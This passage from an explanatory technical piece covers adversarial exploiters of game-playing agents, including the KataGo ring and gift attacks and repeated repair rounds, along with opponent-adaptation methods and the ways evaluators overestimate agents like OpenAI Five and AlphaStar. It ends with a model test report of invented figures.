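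The exploiter's win rate fell from 87 percent to around 10 percent against both versions. But the version trained only against the exploiter could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. The version with mixed training did better, although the ordinary blocker beat it in 57 percent of games, up from 48 percent before the repair. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that help against normal blockers but are easy for an exploiter to manipulate. If so, the repair made the runner safer partly by depriving it of useful information. The runner may also have needed more training against the ordinary blocker.

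The researchers then trained a new exploiter against each repaired runner, and the new exploiters won at least as often as the old one had. Like the old exploiter, they lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, whereas the old one had made it fall without touching it. The new exploiters also beat the original runner, so it was already vulnerable to tripping before fine-tuning, and the researchers had missed this weakness in their first search.

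Gleave and colleagues still see some progress, because the new exploiters had to physically interfere with the runner instead of confusing it. Tripping a runner is also closer to what a blocker is supposed to do. The researchers thought repeated fine-tuning might protect against a range of exploiters, but in this experiment they repaired only one agent, once. The best evidence on repeated repairs comes from Go.

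### KataGo and the ring attack

KataGo learned Go by self-play. Its neural network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo uses both to search through possible continuations before each move, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. More visits make it stronger. It plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe with no search, and is much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

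Wang and colleagues trained their exploiter with a version of KataGo's learning method. They trained it only on data from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of copying it. Like the exploiter of Timbers and colleagues, it used the frozen agent's network, here KataGo's, to predict replies when it looked ahead. They first matched it against an early version of KataGo that did not search, so that it would not lose every game, and moved it on to stronger versions and more search as it improved.

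The result was the ring attack, also called the cyclic attack, which exploits KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the exploiter captured the ring. The table shows the exploiter's results against the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022. The exploiter always used 600 visits.

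| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search helps KataGo, but nobody could play a normal game with enough of it to stop the attack.

A good Go player who knows the exploiter's strategy can also carry out the attack without its network or millions of practice games. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the exploiter's games and then used the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

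### Training on attack positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. This share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other forms of the attack and Wu added positions from those forms.

The repair seemed to work at first. By May 2023, the original exploiter lost all 50 games against the latest network, even though that network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter against the repaired networks for another 1,155 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). The retrained exploiter won 47 percent of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5 percent of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still built a ring, but in a slightly different way.

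*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* repeated the test on networks that had received more than twice as much of this defensive training. The table's last column shows the computing used to train the exploiter, including the training of any earlier exploiter it started from, as a share of the computing used to train the KataGo network.

| KataGo network | Exploiter | KataGo's visits | Exploiter wins | Exploiter's computing |
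|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Narrow ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Narrow ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The original exploiter's training compute is 10 percent of KataGo's here, not the 14 percent that Wang and colleagues reported, because the two papers estimate KataGo's training compute differently.

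The gift exploiter found a new kind of weakness. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would then need to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the exploiter's stones that had seemed lost survives. Giving up the two stones would have been a bad move even without this rule. KataGo had trained under the rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

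The researchers started this exploiter from a checkpoint of the original one, saved before it had learned the ring attack, to encourage it to explore. The exploiters that started from later checkpoints all found more ring attacks. If the researchers had started only from the finished ring exploiter, they would probably have missed the gift attack.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and narrow-ring exploiters to KataGo's training. By May, the narrow-ring exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 percent to 3 percent. The gift exploiter had gone from winning 91 percent of games to no wins in 200 games at 512 visits. The repair would therefore have passed a test that used only these two known exploiters.

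The researchers then trained the large-ring exploiter, which won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits. They started from the exploiter that Wang and colleagues had retrained in 2023 and needed only 293 more GPU-days, about 0.7 percent of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the KataGo network. The 9 percent in the table is the compute needed to train the exploiter from scratch, but an attacker with a copy of the 2023 exploiter needs only the extra training.

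The 56 percent win rate against the May 2024 network and the 27 percent against the December 2023 network come from different exploiters, so the difference doesn't mean that more defensive training made KataGo worse. The large-ring exploiter was also the stronger one against the December network, where it won 35 percent at the same 65,536 visits.

The gift exploiter did much worse against some older KataGo networks than against the one it had trained on, but Wu found that the older networks also misjudged the gift positions. He thought the exploiter had probably specialized in steering one particular network into these positions. An exploiter can therefore fail against an agent that has the same weakness because it can't bring about the positions that expose it. An evaluator can check for this by starting matches from the critical positions, as in the search for bad match situations.

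The most recent KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that same month, and the researchers did not attack those. Their results show that the repairs of 2022 to 2024 were incomplete, but not how vulnerable KataGo is in 2026.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu repaired KataGo after each attack became public. The researchers also automated this cycle, starting with the unrepaired network of June 2022 and the original ring exploiter. Each round had two stages:

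1. Fine-tune the agent. It plays 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze the agent and continue training the exploiter until it beats the agent or reaches a limit on computing.

The self-play games were meant to keep the agent good at ordinary Go. In preliminary experiments, the agent often became much weaker against its old self if self-play made up 80 percent or less of its training data. If the share was 95 percent or more, the agent was slower to learn to resist the exploiter. Games against the exploiter made up 18 percent of the games but only about 10 percent of the data, because the agent learned only from its own moves in those games.

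The agent learned to beat every exploiter it trained against. With 256 visits, it soon won more than 95 percent of these games, but rarely all of them. It also kept beating the exploiters from all earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. The single-opponent version of the humanoid runner had no such games in its training data to protect it against forgetting.

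After the ninth round of defense, the researchers tested the final agent against three exploiters. One was the next exploiter in the series. They trained the other two without using any of the agent's intermediate versions, starting one from the early checkpoint that had also led to the gift exploiter and the other from the original ring exploiter.

| Exploiter | Agent's visits | Exploiter wins | Exploiter's computing |
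|---|---|---|---|
| Next in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Next in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Separate, from the early checkpoint | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Separate, from the early checkpoint | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Separate, from the ring exploiter | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Separate, from the ring exploiter | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The agent had lost to rings from the start and had then trained against nine ring exploiters, yet all three new exploiters beat it with rings. The rings differed in size, position, and the small group of enemy stones inside them. A human who knows how to defend against one of these attacks can defend against nearly all of them. The agent seems to have learned defenses against particular rings instead of the general rule that a ring with no liberties gets captured.

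The exploiter from the early checkpoint is the clearest example. It leaves many of its stones where the agent could capture them on the next move, then threatens to cut the agent's ring at a weak point. The agent should capture some of these stones, but it fills the gap to keep the ring connected, and the exploiter captures the entire ring.

After 500 GPU-days of training, this exploiter won 60 percent of its games against the agent at 256 visits. The original exploiter had taken longer to learn to beat the unrepaired network, so nine rounds of defense had not made the agent harder to attack at low levels of search.

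### When the exploiter is the one that failed

The nine rounds also show how easily a retest can give false reassurance. In rounds five, six and eight, the new exploiter did badly when the agent used 16 or more visits. If the researchers had stopped after one of these rounds, they could have reported that a newly trained exploiter had failed and that the repair had worked.

The exploiter from the ninth round beat every earlier version of the agent, including the three that had seemed robust. The researchers think that those three versions were no stronger than the final one, and that the exploiters trained against them had got stuck. Two of those three exploiters had also trained only briefly. The retest rule should therefore require that the new exploiter get at least as much training as the one that broke the original agent, so that it has a fair chance to succeed.

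The two separate exploiters stopped improving once they won around 5 percent of games against 4,096 visits. This may be the best that such exploiters can do, but the original ring exploiter also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. The exploiter that won 42 percent at 65,536 visits had never trained against more than 512, so training against shallow search can produce a strategy that beats deep search. The researchers couldn't predict which training runs would find such a strategy.

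### Changing the network

Another possible repair is to change the agent's design. The researchers tried this with the vision transformer mentioned earlier, which they trained from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans. It won two of three games against professionals but still lost to ring attacks.

The original ring exploiter had never played this program, yet it won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. Amateurs beat this exploiter, so a top player should almost never lose to it. After fine-tuning, the exploiter won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

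In total, the exploiter used 467 percent as much computing as the transformer's training, mostly because the transformer had trained so briefly. The fine-tuning alone took about 409 GPU-days, or 73 percent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that attacking the transformer takes as little computing, relative to its training, as attacking KataGo. A much larger transformer might also do better.

### How much the repairs helped

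The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The original exploiter won 97 percent of games against the unrepaired network at 4,096 visits, and no exploiter of a repaired KataGo network did as well at that visit count. The narrow-ring exploiter built almost the same shape every time, which suggests that defensive training had left it fewer ways to win. Wang and colleagues had found that retraining their exploiter took more computing for each percentage point of win rate than the original attack had. They thought it plausible that with much more defensive training, exploiting KataGo could require a prohibitive amount of computing.

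*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* divides the least computing needed to produce an exploiter with a given win rate by the computing used to train the agent. For a 50 percent win rate, this ratio can't exceed 1, because an exact copy of the agent would win half its games against it. Each successful exploiter gives a tighter upper limit. At 4,096 visits, the limit is about 0.10 for the unrepaired network, 0.09 for the May 2024 network and 0.26 for the agent after nine rounds. The true ratios could be lower, because a better attack might need less computing. The 0.26 also includes the computing used to train all the earlier exploiters in the series.

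Exploiters won less often when the agent searched more, but this is weak evidence of a repair because more search makes any Go program stronger. The researchers therefore compared each result with the extra search an agent needs to beat a copy of itself with fixed search. The agents needed more extra search than this to beat the strongest exploiters. The gift exploiter and the two separate exploiters were easier to overcome with search.

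The nine-round repair also made the agent weaker in ordinary play. When the final agent played the original KataGo network, with both using 4,096 visits, the original won 66 percent of the games, a difference of about 115 Elo points. An evaluator who reported only the results against exploiters would miss this loss. The researchers accepted it because they cared mainly about robustness, while KataGo's developer had been more cautious because he cared mainly about ordinary strength.

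By a human standard, all the repairs failed. The researchers call an agent human-robust if an ordinarily skilled person could not take over at any point in its games and consistently get a much better result. An amateur can stop the ring attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. A player can stop the gift attack just by keeping the two stones.

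The best reason for optimism is that training an agent to block a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the agent took 282 GPU-days, while training the exploiters took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Faster ways of finding attacks would let an agent train against far more of them, and the researchers think a large enough collection might protect it fully. They also suggest methods such as PSRO, which might find the ring attack during training, and agents that keep learning while an attacker is learning to beat them.

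### Adapting to one opponent can help another

An agent that keeps learning during play wouldn't have to repeat the same mistake in every game. But a change that helps against the current opponent can create a weakness that a different opponent can exploit.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the size of the problem. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each. An agent that plays each move a third of the time scores 0 on average. If it switches to paper in a share $m$ of the rounds and plays as before in the others, its results become

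$$\text{score against this opponent} = 0.25\,m, \qquad \text{exploitability} = m.$$

An agent that always plays paper earns 0.25 per round from this opponent but loses every round to someone who always plays scissors. The opponent could also trap the agent by playing rock often at first and switching to scissors once the agent has adapted.

Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, tried to get most of the benefit of adapting while limiting this risk. Their agent records a few games against the new opponent and builds a model of it, which is another policy that the agent can practice against. If the model only copied the recorded moves, the agent would overfit to them. Shen and How therefore choose the model $p'$ that minimizes

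$$D(p') + \lambda_1 C(p') + \lambda_2 L(p').$$

Here $D$ is the regularization term, which measures how far the model's behavior is from that of a varied group of opponents from the agent's earlier training. It keeps the model from exaggerating the habits of one opponent. $C$ measures how badly the model predicts the moves in the recorded games. $L$ is lower when the model does better against the agent. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the last two terms count.

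The term $L$ matters because a more balanced model isn't always enough. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a model that plays rock even slightly too often is still to play paper every time. If the model also learns to beat the agent, it will move toward scissors as soon as the agent plays too much paper, and the agent will have to adjust.

### Testing the regularized model

Shen and How tested the method on two simulated bodies, a swimmer and a four-legged ant. The agent and its opponent each controlled some of the same body's joints, with the agent trying to move the body forward and the opponent trying to move it backward. The agent was a group of five policies trained against a group of five opponents.

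The researchers first trained an exploiter against the agent. The agent then adapted to this exploiter using ten recorded games, or 5,000 time steps. As the agent adapted, a copy of the exploiter kept training against it. The researchers measured how well the agent adapted by its results against the original exploiter, and how exploitable it became by its results against the copy.

Two reference methods set the scale for the adaptation and robustness scores. One trained the agent directly against the first exploiter, and it defines an adaptation score of 1 and a robustness score of 0. This method is unrealistic because it requires unlimited access to that opponent. The other trained the agent only against the five old opponents, and it defines an adaptation score of 0 and a robustness score of 1.

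| Opponent model | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without the old opponents ($D$) | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without the recorded games ($C$) | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Without learning to beat the agent ($L$) | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

With all three terms, the agent got at least half the benefit of training directly against the new opponent and kept most or all of its robustness. Without the old opponents, it adapted slightly better but became easier to exploit than an agent trained directly against the first exploiter. Removing $L$ made little difference for the swimmer but reduced the ant's robustness from 0.79 to 0.25.

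Shen and How chose the weights separately for each body based on the results against both exploiters. The scores therefore partly reflect opponents used to tune the method, and new exploiters might do better against the agent. The large drop without the old opponents is harder to explain by tuning, since it appears for both bodies.

### Training an agent to adapt

An agent can also learn how to adapt before it meets a new opponent. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, train a base policy so that a few games against any opponent are enough to turn it into a good policy against that opponent. If $\theta$ stands for the base policy's network weights and $F_i$ for its loss against opponent $i$ (lower is better), one step of adaptation gives

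$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla F_i(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. Training then chooses $\theta$ to minimize the sum of $F_i(\theta_i)$ over all the training opponents. The base policy may therefore be mediocre against everyone at first, as long as it improves quickly.

An agent trained to adapt to its opponents can still overfit, because it may learn to adapt only to players like those it trained against. Wu and colleagues therefore generate new opponents during training. Some learn to do well against the agent even after it has adapted to them, so they exploit its way of learning. Others learn to play differently from the existing opponents.

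In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a language model with about four billion parameters. The model plays three games in a row against the same opponent. After each game, it writes a note about what went wrong and what to try next, then reads its notes before the next game. Its weights stay the same during play, so it adapts only through the notes.

During training, the reward for each game is its improvement on the game before. If $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ are the results of the three games, then before any discounting the rewards add up to

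$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3.$$

Only the last game counts toward this total, so the model can use the first two to learn about its opponent. In tic-tac-toe, its training opponents were a tree-search program, a player that favored certain patterns and a random player. In Kuhn poker, they were conservative, aggressive and intermediate players.

After training, MAGE had a success rate of 67.2 percent in tic-tac-toe against a tree-search opponent, compared with 60.2 percent for LAMER, an earlier method that also learns across several games. These rates match 86 and 77 successes out of 128, and if the test had 128 trials, the gap could easily be due to chance. In Kuhn poker, MAGE reached 65.6 percent, the highest rate possible in the test, but so did a method that hadn't trained to adapt across games. Prompting alone reached 64.8 percent, so this test left almost no room for adaptation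 to help.

Yang and colleagues also tested MAGE against opponents it had not trained against. In tic-tac-toe, it faced a stronger tree-search program that is almost impossible to beat, and drew 81.2 percent of its first games and 100 percent of its last. In Kuhn poker, it reached the maximum of 50.8 percent against a nearly optimal player. Because these opponents make almost no mistakes, the results show that MAGE can play well against a strong opponent, but they don't show that it can find a new opponent's weaknesses.

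The rise from 81.2 to 100 percent may not even show learning. The paper defines its main measure as the chance of succeeding at least once in the first $k$ games. If the draw rate follows this definition, an agent that drew 81.2 percent of its games and learned nothing would still reach

$$1 - (1 - 0.812)^3 \approx 99.3\%$$

after three games. The success rate in the third game alone, compared with that in the first, would be better evidence of adaptation.

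All of these opponents also followed fixed strategies, so none of them tried to exploit how MAGE learns. An evaluator could apply the retest rule to such an agent by treating the three games as one long game and training an exploiter rewarded only for winning the last. The exploiter might learn to lose the first two games in a way that leads MAGE to write bad advice for itself.

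## Why evaluators overestimate skill and what a test report should say

At a tournament in August 2017, OpenAI tested a bot for the video game Dota 2 in one-against-one matches with professionals. Sumail, a top player in this format, lost six games in a row to it and called it unbeatable. OpenAI also let other players there try to beat the bot by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three ways to win, which OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes. One was to lead the game's computer-controlled soldiers on a chase around the map until the bot's tower fell. Another was to buy two items at the start that made the player faster than the bot. The third was to land several attacks in quick succession, which takes great skill and is closer to ordinary good play.

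Sumail's verdict was reasonable for the games he had played. Misjudgments like this have several causes, and they need different remedies.

### Testing with the training opponents

OpenAI tracked the bot's progress with a skill rating computed from games between versions of the bot. These versions chose their equipment from a list of a few dozen combinations, so the rating couldn't measure how well the bot would play against other equipment. A professional called Pajkatt then beat the bot by buying a magic wand, which restores health, unusually early. He baited the bot into a fight and healed himself. OpenAI explains that the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but had never played against someone with an early wand.

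Games against training opponents show whether training is working, but they can mislead evaluators who use them to predict results against other opponents. Gleave and colleagues point out that the humanoid agents they studied were trained by self-play to make them robust to different opponents, and that self-play policies that appear strong can still have serious failures that are hard to find. A test report should therefore include results against held-out opponents and exploiters, listed separately from results against training opponents.

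### Reading intentions into movement

The humanoid runner would dodge a blocker whether it understood what the blocker was trying to do or had only learned to steer around upright bodies. Videos of ordinary matches therefore can't show which explanation is right, even though the dodge looks like understanding. Evaluators can distinguish the two by testing the runner against a blocker lying on the ground. In that test, the runner falls over without any contact.

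People also read motives into cooperation. OpenAI (2019) let people play Dota 2 alongside its later five-player system, OpenAI Five. One player, Sheever, said of a system-controlled teammate that had sacrificed its character for hers, "he believed in me". The system had trained with copies of itself in all five positions. A policy that had learned to protect any teammate in that situation would have done the same regardless of how she had played.

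Tools that highlight what a network responds to can encourage the same mistake. For the Pong agents that use the enemy's paddle to locate the ball, they highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer may conclude that the agents follow all three sensibly, as Blüml and colleagues point out. The highlighting shows which parts of the screen matter to the network, but not how the network uses them.

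Developers can misread their own agents. Before one match in 2017, OpenAI's newest bot kept losing health at the start of the game, and the team considered going back to an older version. They then noticed that the rest of its play was excellent and decided that it was baiting other bots into attacking. Both the first explanation and this more flattering one are interpretations of the bot's movements.

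An evaluator can test an interpretation of an agent's behavior in situations where a simpler rule would predict something different. If TiZero, the simulated soccer team, understood offside, it would avoid passing to clearly offside players wherever they stood, but the search for bad situations found positions where it does pass to them. If no such test is possible, the report should describe the behavior ("the runner gets past standing blockers") without claiming that the agent understands what it is doing.

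### Showing selected matches

Suppose a soccer agent scores on 30 percent of its attempts. After 100 attempts, its developer has about 30 goals, enough for a long video in which the agent never misses. Every clip would be real, but viewers could not tell from the video how often the agent scores.

Choosing when to announce results can have a similar effect. AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals 5–0 each in December 2018. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that DeepMind kept these matches secret until a broadcast in January. AlphaStar lost the only match it played live in that broadcast. DeepMind released the replays of all 11 games, so outsiders could check the whole series. But someone who hears about a private test only after it has gone well can't know how many other tests there were, or whether the developer would have announced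 a bad result.

Selecting clips can also exaggerate a weakness, as with those of the penalty striker falling over. A developer can avoid both problems by deciding in advance which matches to publish, such as every hundredth one.

### Taking an average for a guarantee

Suppose the runner meets the exploiter in one match out of twenty and an ordinary blocker in the rest. It wins 53 percent of games against the ordinary blocker and 14 percent against the exploiter, so its average win rate is

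$$0.95 \times 53 + 0.05 \times 14 = 51.05 \text{ percent}.$$

The average has fallen by only two percentage points. Its standard error in a test of 1,000 games is about 1.6 points, so an evaluator could easily attribute the drop to chance. Separating the results by opponent shows the problem clearly. The runner would win about 7 of its 50 games against the exploiter, compared with 26 or 27 of 50 against the ordinary blocker.

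A perfect record has limits as well. Suppose an agent is unbeaten in 100 independent matches. If its true chance of losing a match is $q$, the chance of such a record is $(1-q)^{100}$. To find the 95 percent upper bound on $q$, set this chance equal to 0.05:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

If the agent's true loss rate were above about 3 percent, a test of this size would have produced at least one loss more than 95 percent of the time. For other large tests with no losses, the upper bound on the loss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of matches.

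The bound applies only to opponents drawn in the same way as those in the test, so it doesn't cover an exploiter, which isn't a random draw from ordinary opponents. The matches must also be independent. Suppose the agent played ten matches against each of ten opponents and won them all, and each opponent either always beats the agent or never does. The test then contains only ten independent results, and the 95 percent upper bound on the share of opponents that beat the agent is $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26 percent.

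### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI Five played Dota 2's five-against-five format with some restrictions. Each team defends a base and wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the other team's base. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recognize that one match doesn't prove that an agent can handle everything human players might try. OpenAI therefore let the public play against the system for four days to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently.

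OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 of them, to 29 teams. Its wins include 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, some before play had started. Excluding those games lowers its win rate slightly, from 99.4% to 99.0%.

| What is counted | Total | Human successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 7,257 | 42 | 0.6% |
| Games the humans did not abandon | 4,117 | 42 | 1.0% |
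| Teams that won at least once | 3,193 | 29 | 0.9% |

This was an excellent record by any of these measures, but the losses were not spread evenly. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three others each won three in a row. The three streaks don't fit the totals that Berner and colleagues give, which leave 32 wins for the other 28 winning teams. Only four of those can be repeat wins, and three streaks of three would need six. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* counts only two teams with streaks of three or more.

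The team with ten wins won them in a row, according to ONE Esports. Its players spread out to attack along separate paths and avoided group fights. They used invisibility to escape, stopped the soldiers that OpenAI Five needed to attack their buildings, and bought items that destroy buildings quickly. OpenAI Five was too slow to defend its ancient. It relied heavily on group fights, so avoiding them may have taken away much of its advantage. OpenAI had also switched off learning for the event, so the team could repeat its plan against the same policy.

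Luck is an unlikely explanation for this streak. Even a team with a 50 percent chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. The overall loss rate of 0.6 percent is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI Five would do against this team.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that humans took 459 games to get their first win at the event. An evaluator who stopped just before that win would have used the last calculation to get an upper bound of about 0.65 percent on the loss rate. The loss rate for the whole event was 0.58 percent, so the bound held for the average game, but the evaluator could not have learned from it that one team would find a plan that worked ten times in a row.

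Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots, although players had worked together to catalog weaknesses. The results mostly support him, since few teams won twice. However, the event lasted only four days and allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters. The choice of characters matters, since an earlier version lost a game to strong players after the audience deliberately picked a bad set of characters for it (OpenAI, 2018).

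A high win rate against the public also doesn't mean that an agent is close to unbeatable. Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent from scratch with the final code, using about a fifth as much computing. It won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It had learned by self-play, not by training against OpenAI Five, so it was a stronger player rather than an exploiter. No team in the public event had been trained in a similar way.

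### AlphaStar against people who knew and people who didn't

AlphaStar lost its live match to MaNa, one of the professionals it had beaten 5–0. The live version had to move a camera around the map as a human does, while the earlier versions could see every visible part of the map at once. *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, reports that this type of agent had reached a rating above 7,000 on an internal leaderboard, well above the ratings it gives for the two professionals.

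The Escapist attributes the loss to AlphaStar's tendency to move its army as a single group, which MaNa noticed and exploited. Korzekwa considers three explanations. The agent may have had trouble with the camera, it may have trained too little, or AlphaStar may have had exploitable flaws all along that MaNa took six games to find. Korzekwa favors the first two, partly because the live agent had trained for only a week, but finds the third hard to dismiss. An agent learns to counter only the tactics that other agents use during its training, and MaNa's may not have been among them.

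DeepMind's ratings make the first two explanations less convincing. The agent with the camera had almost the same rating as one without it, and both reached that level within seven days of training. Neither the camera nor the short training should therefore have mattered much, unless the ratings were a poor guide to play against humans. In that case, this is another example of overestimating an agent by testing it in its own league. One match isn't enough to settle the question, since even a much better player sometimes loses.

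Later in 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public European servers, and players who suspected they had met it published their replays. Korzekwa reports that they found AlphaStar sometimes trapped its own units in its base with buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one enemy, or stuck with a failing strategy. He estimates that the accounts people first identified as AlphaStar were still winning about 90 to 95 percent of their matches.

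DeepMind published its final results in October, in a second post titled *AlphaStar* (2019). AlphaStar now played with a camera and under speed limits that a professional had approved, and it ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. MaNa praised it but said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts it in the top 0.15 percent of the region's 90,000 players, or about 135 people.

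Because AlphaStar played anonymously, its games were a fair test of how it does against ordinary opponents, who had no reason to change their play, but a weak test of how easily it could be exploited. Most opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and couldn't choose to play the same agent again, whereas the teams facing OpenAI Five could.

### High scores on games that become easier

Evidence from single-player games supports the same conclusion. Blüml and colleagues, whose altered version of Pong appeared earlier, also changed many other Atari games, usually to make them easier. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In *Kangaroo*, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts so that the player could walk safely to the goal.

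In a test of several kinds of agents on 17 games, every kind did worse overall on the altered versions. In a closer comparison on 15 games, IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half its score on ten. An agent that could judge traffic should find a road of parked cars easy, so if an agent does worse when the cars are parked, its high score on the original game overstates what it learned.

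The people in the study improved on most of these games, but part of their gain may come from practice. They had 10 to 15 minutes to learn the original game, then played it for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. The researchers also deliberately chose 15 alterations that they expected people to handle well and on which most agents did badly, so the size of the gap between people and agents doesn't apply to a typical alteration. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another.

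IMPALA still scored above the expert human level on average across the altered games. Agents that used decision trees and a list of the objects on the screen lost only about 20 percent overall, although they started from lower scores. The results show that a high score in the training game isn't enough to tell which agents rely on shortcuts, but they don't show that every learned agent does so to the same degree.

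### When a good record is enough

The runner lost to its exploiter even though it had a good record against other opponents. Such records still make a reasonable case that the criticism above is too harsh on learned agents. Most of the humanoid agents easily beat random and motionless opponents, and Gleave and colleagues note that the agents they attacked could beat a range of opponents, so they hadn't merely memorized their training partners.

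Humans lose to strange tactics too. After AlphaStar beat MaNa five times, the professional TLO defended him by saying that it is very difficult to face a new opponent that plays completely unlike a human (Fortune, 2019). If we excuse MaNa's losses, we should perhaps also excuse an agent's first few losses.

The important question then is whether the player recovers. MaNa won his sixth game against AlphaStar, although he was playing a different version. After losing 6–0 to the newest Dota 2 bot, Sumail played the previous day's version and won two games out of three. That version had beaten another top professional 10–0. These cases suggest that the best players can find a way to win within a few games, but the evidence comes from very few people, and the opponent changed each time.

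Most people who played OpenAI Five did not recover. The teams played only about 2.3 games each on average, and more than 99 percent never won. In the Atari study, people coped with most changes within 15 minutes, but those changes were meant to make the games easier. So humans don't reliably recover from unfamiliar play in a few games, but they can, whereas a frozen agent without a memory of earlier games can't. Developers can retrain the agent, as OpenAI did after the early wand, but then the evaluator has a new agent to test.

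Average performance may also be exactly what a user needs. A company that wants a computer opponent for casual players has little reason to care about a weakness that almost nobody will find. For the runner, if a share $f$ of opponents use the exploiter's trick, the average win rate in percent is

$$53 - 39f.$$

The win rate drops by less than half a percentage point when $f$ is one opponent in a hundred, but it falls to 33.5 percent when $f$ is one in two. The average is therefore a good guide as long as $f$ stays small, and the evaluator has to consider what would make it grow. Players who know about the agent, can play it repeatedly and have something to gain will look for its weaknesses and may share them. Players discussed OpenAI Five's weaknesses on public forums during its four-day event, yet its overall record hardly suffered. A trick that takes less skill to use could spread much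 faster.

### A model report

A test report should let each reader find the result that matters to them. The table shows an example report for an imagined agent that plays one-on-one simulated soccer. Each match ends at the first goal, and both players have the same task. All the figures are invented.

| Part | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Claim | The final agent, with its policy frozen, wins about 71 percent of matches against opponents like those in the held-out pool. An opponent that trains against it can win more often than it loses. |
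| Training opponents | The agent played the most recent half of its own saved checkpoints for 500 million steps. These opponents earned a bonus for standing, and almost none of them played from the ground after the first 20 million steps. |
| Held-out results | The final agent played 50 matches against each of 40 new opponents. It won 68 percent against 20 from new runs of the same code, 70 percent against 15 from other developers, and 86 percent against five that moved randomly, stood still or reacted slowly. The 95 percent interval for the average is 66 to 76 percent. Its worst result was 38 percent. Against its training opponents, it won 78 percent. |
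| Exploiter budget | Ten seeds trained for 50 million steps each, after 200 million steps of trials to find good settings. The exploiters could play the agent without limit but had no access to its weights. |
| Best exploiter result | Before the repair, the best exploiter won 83 percent of 1,000 new matches. Three seeds won more than 75 percent, and the other seven won less than 35 percent. |
| Causes found | The exploiter rocks back and forth in a crouch beside the ball, and the agent circles without shooting. The agent wins 90 percent when it can't see the exploiter. A motionless opponent in the same crouch wins only 4 percent. |
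| Repair and retest | The developer trained the agent further, with a fifth of its matches against the exploiter. The old exploiter now wins 6 percent. The best of ten new exploiters, trained with the same budget, wins 64 percent. |
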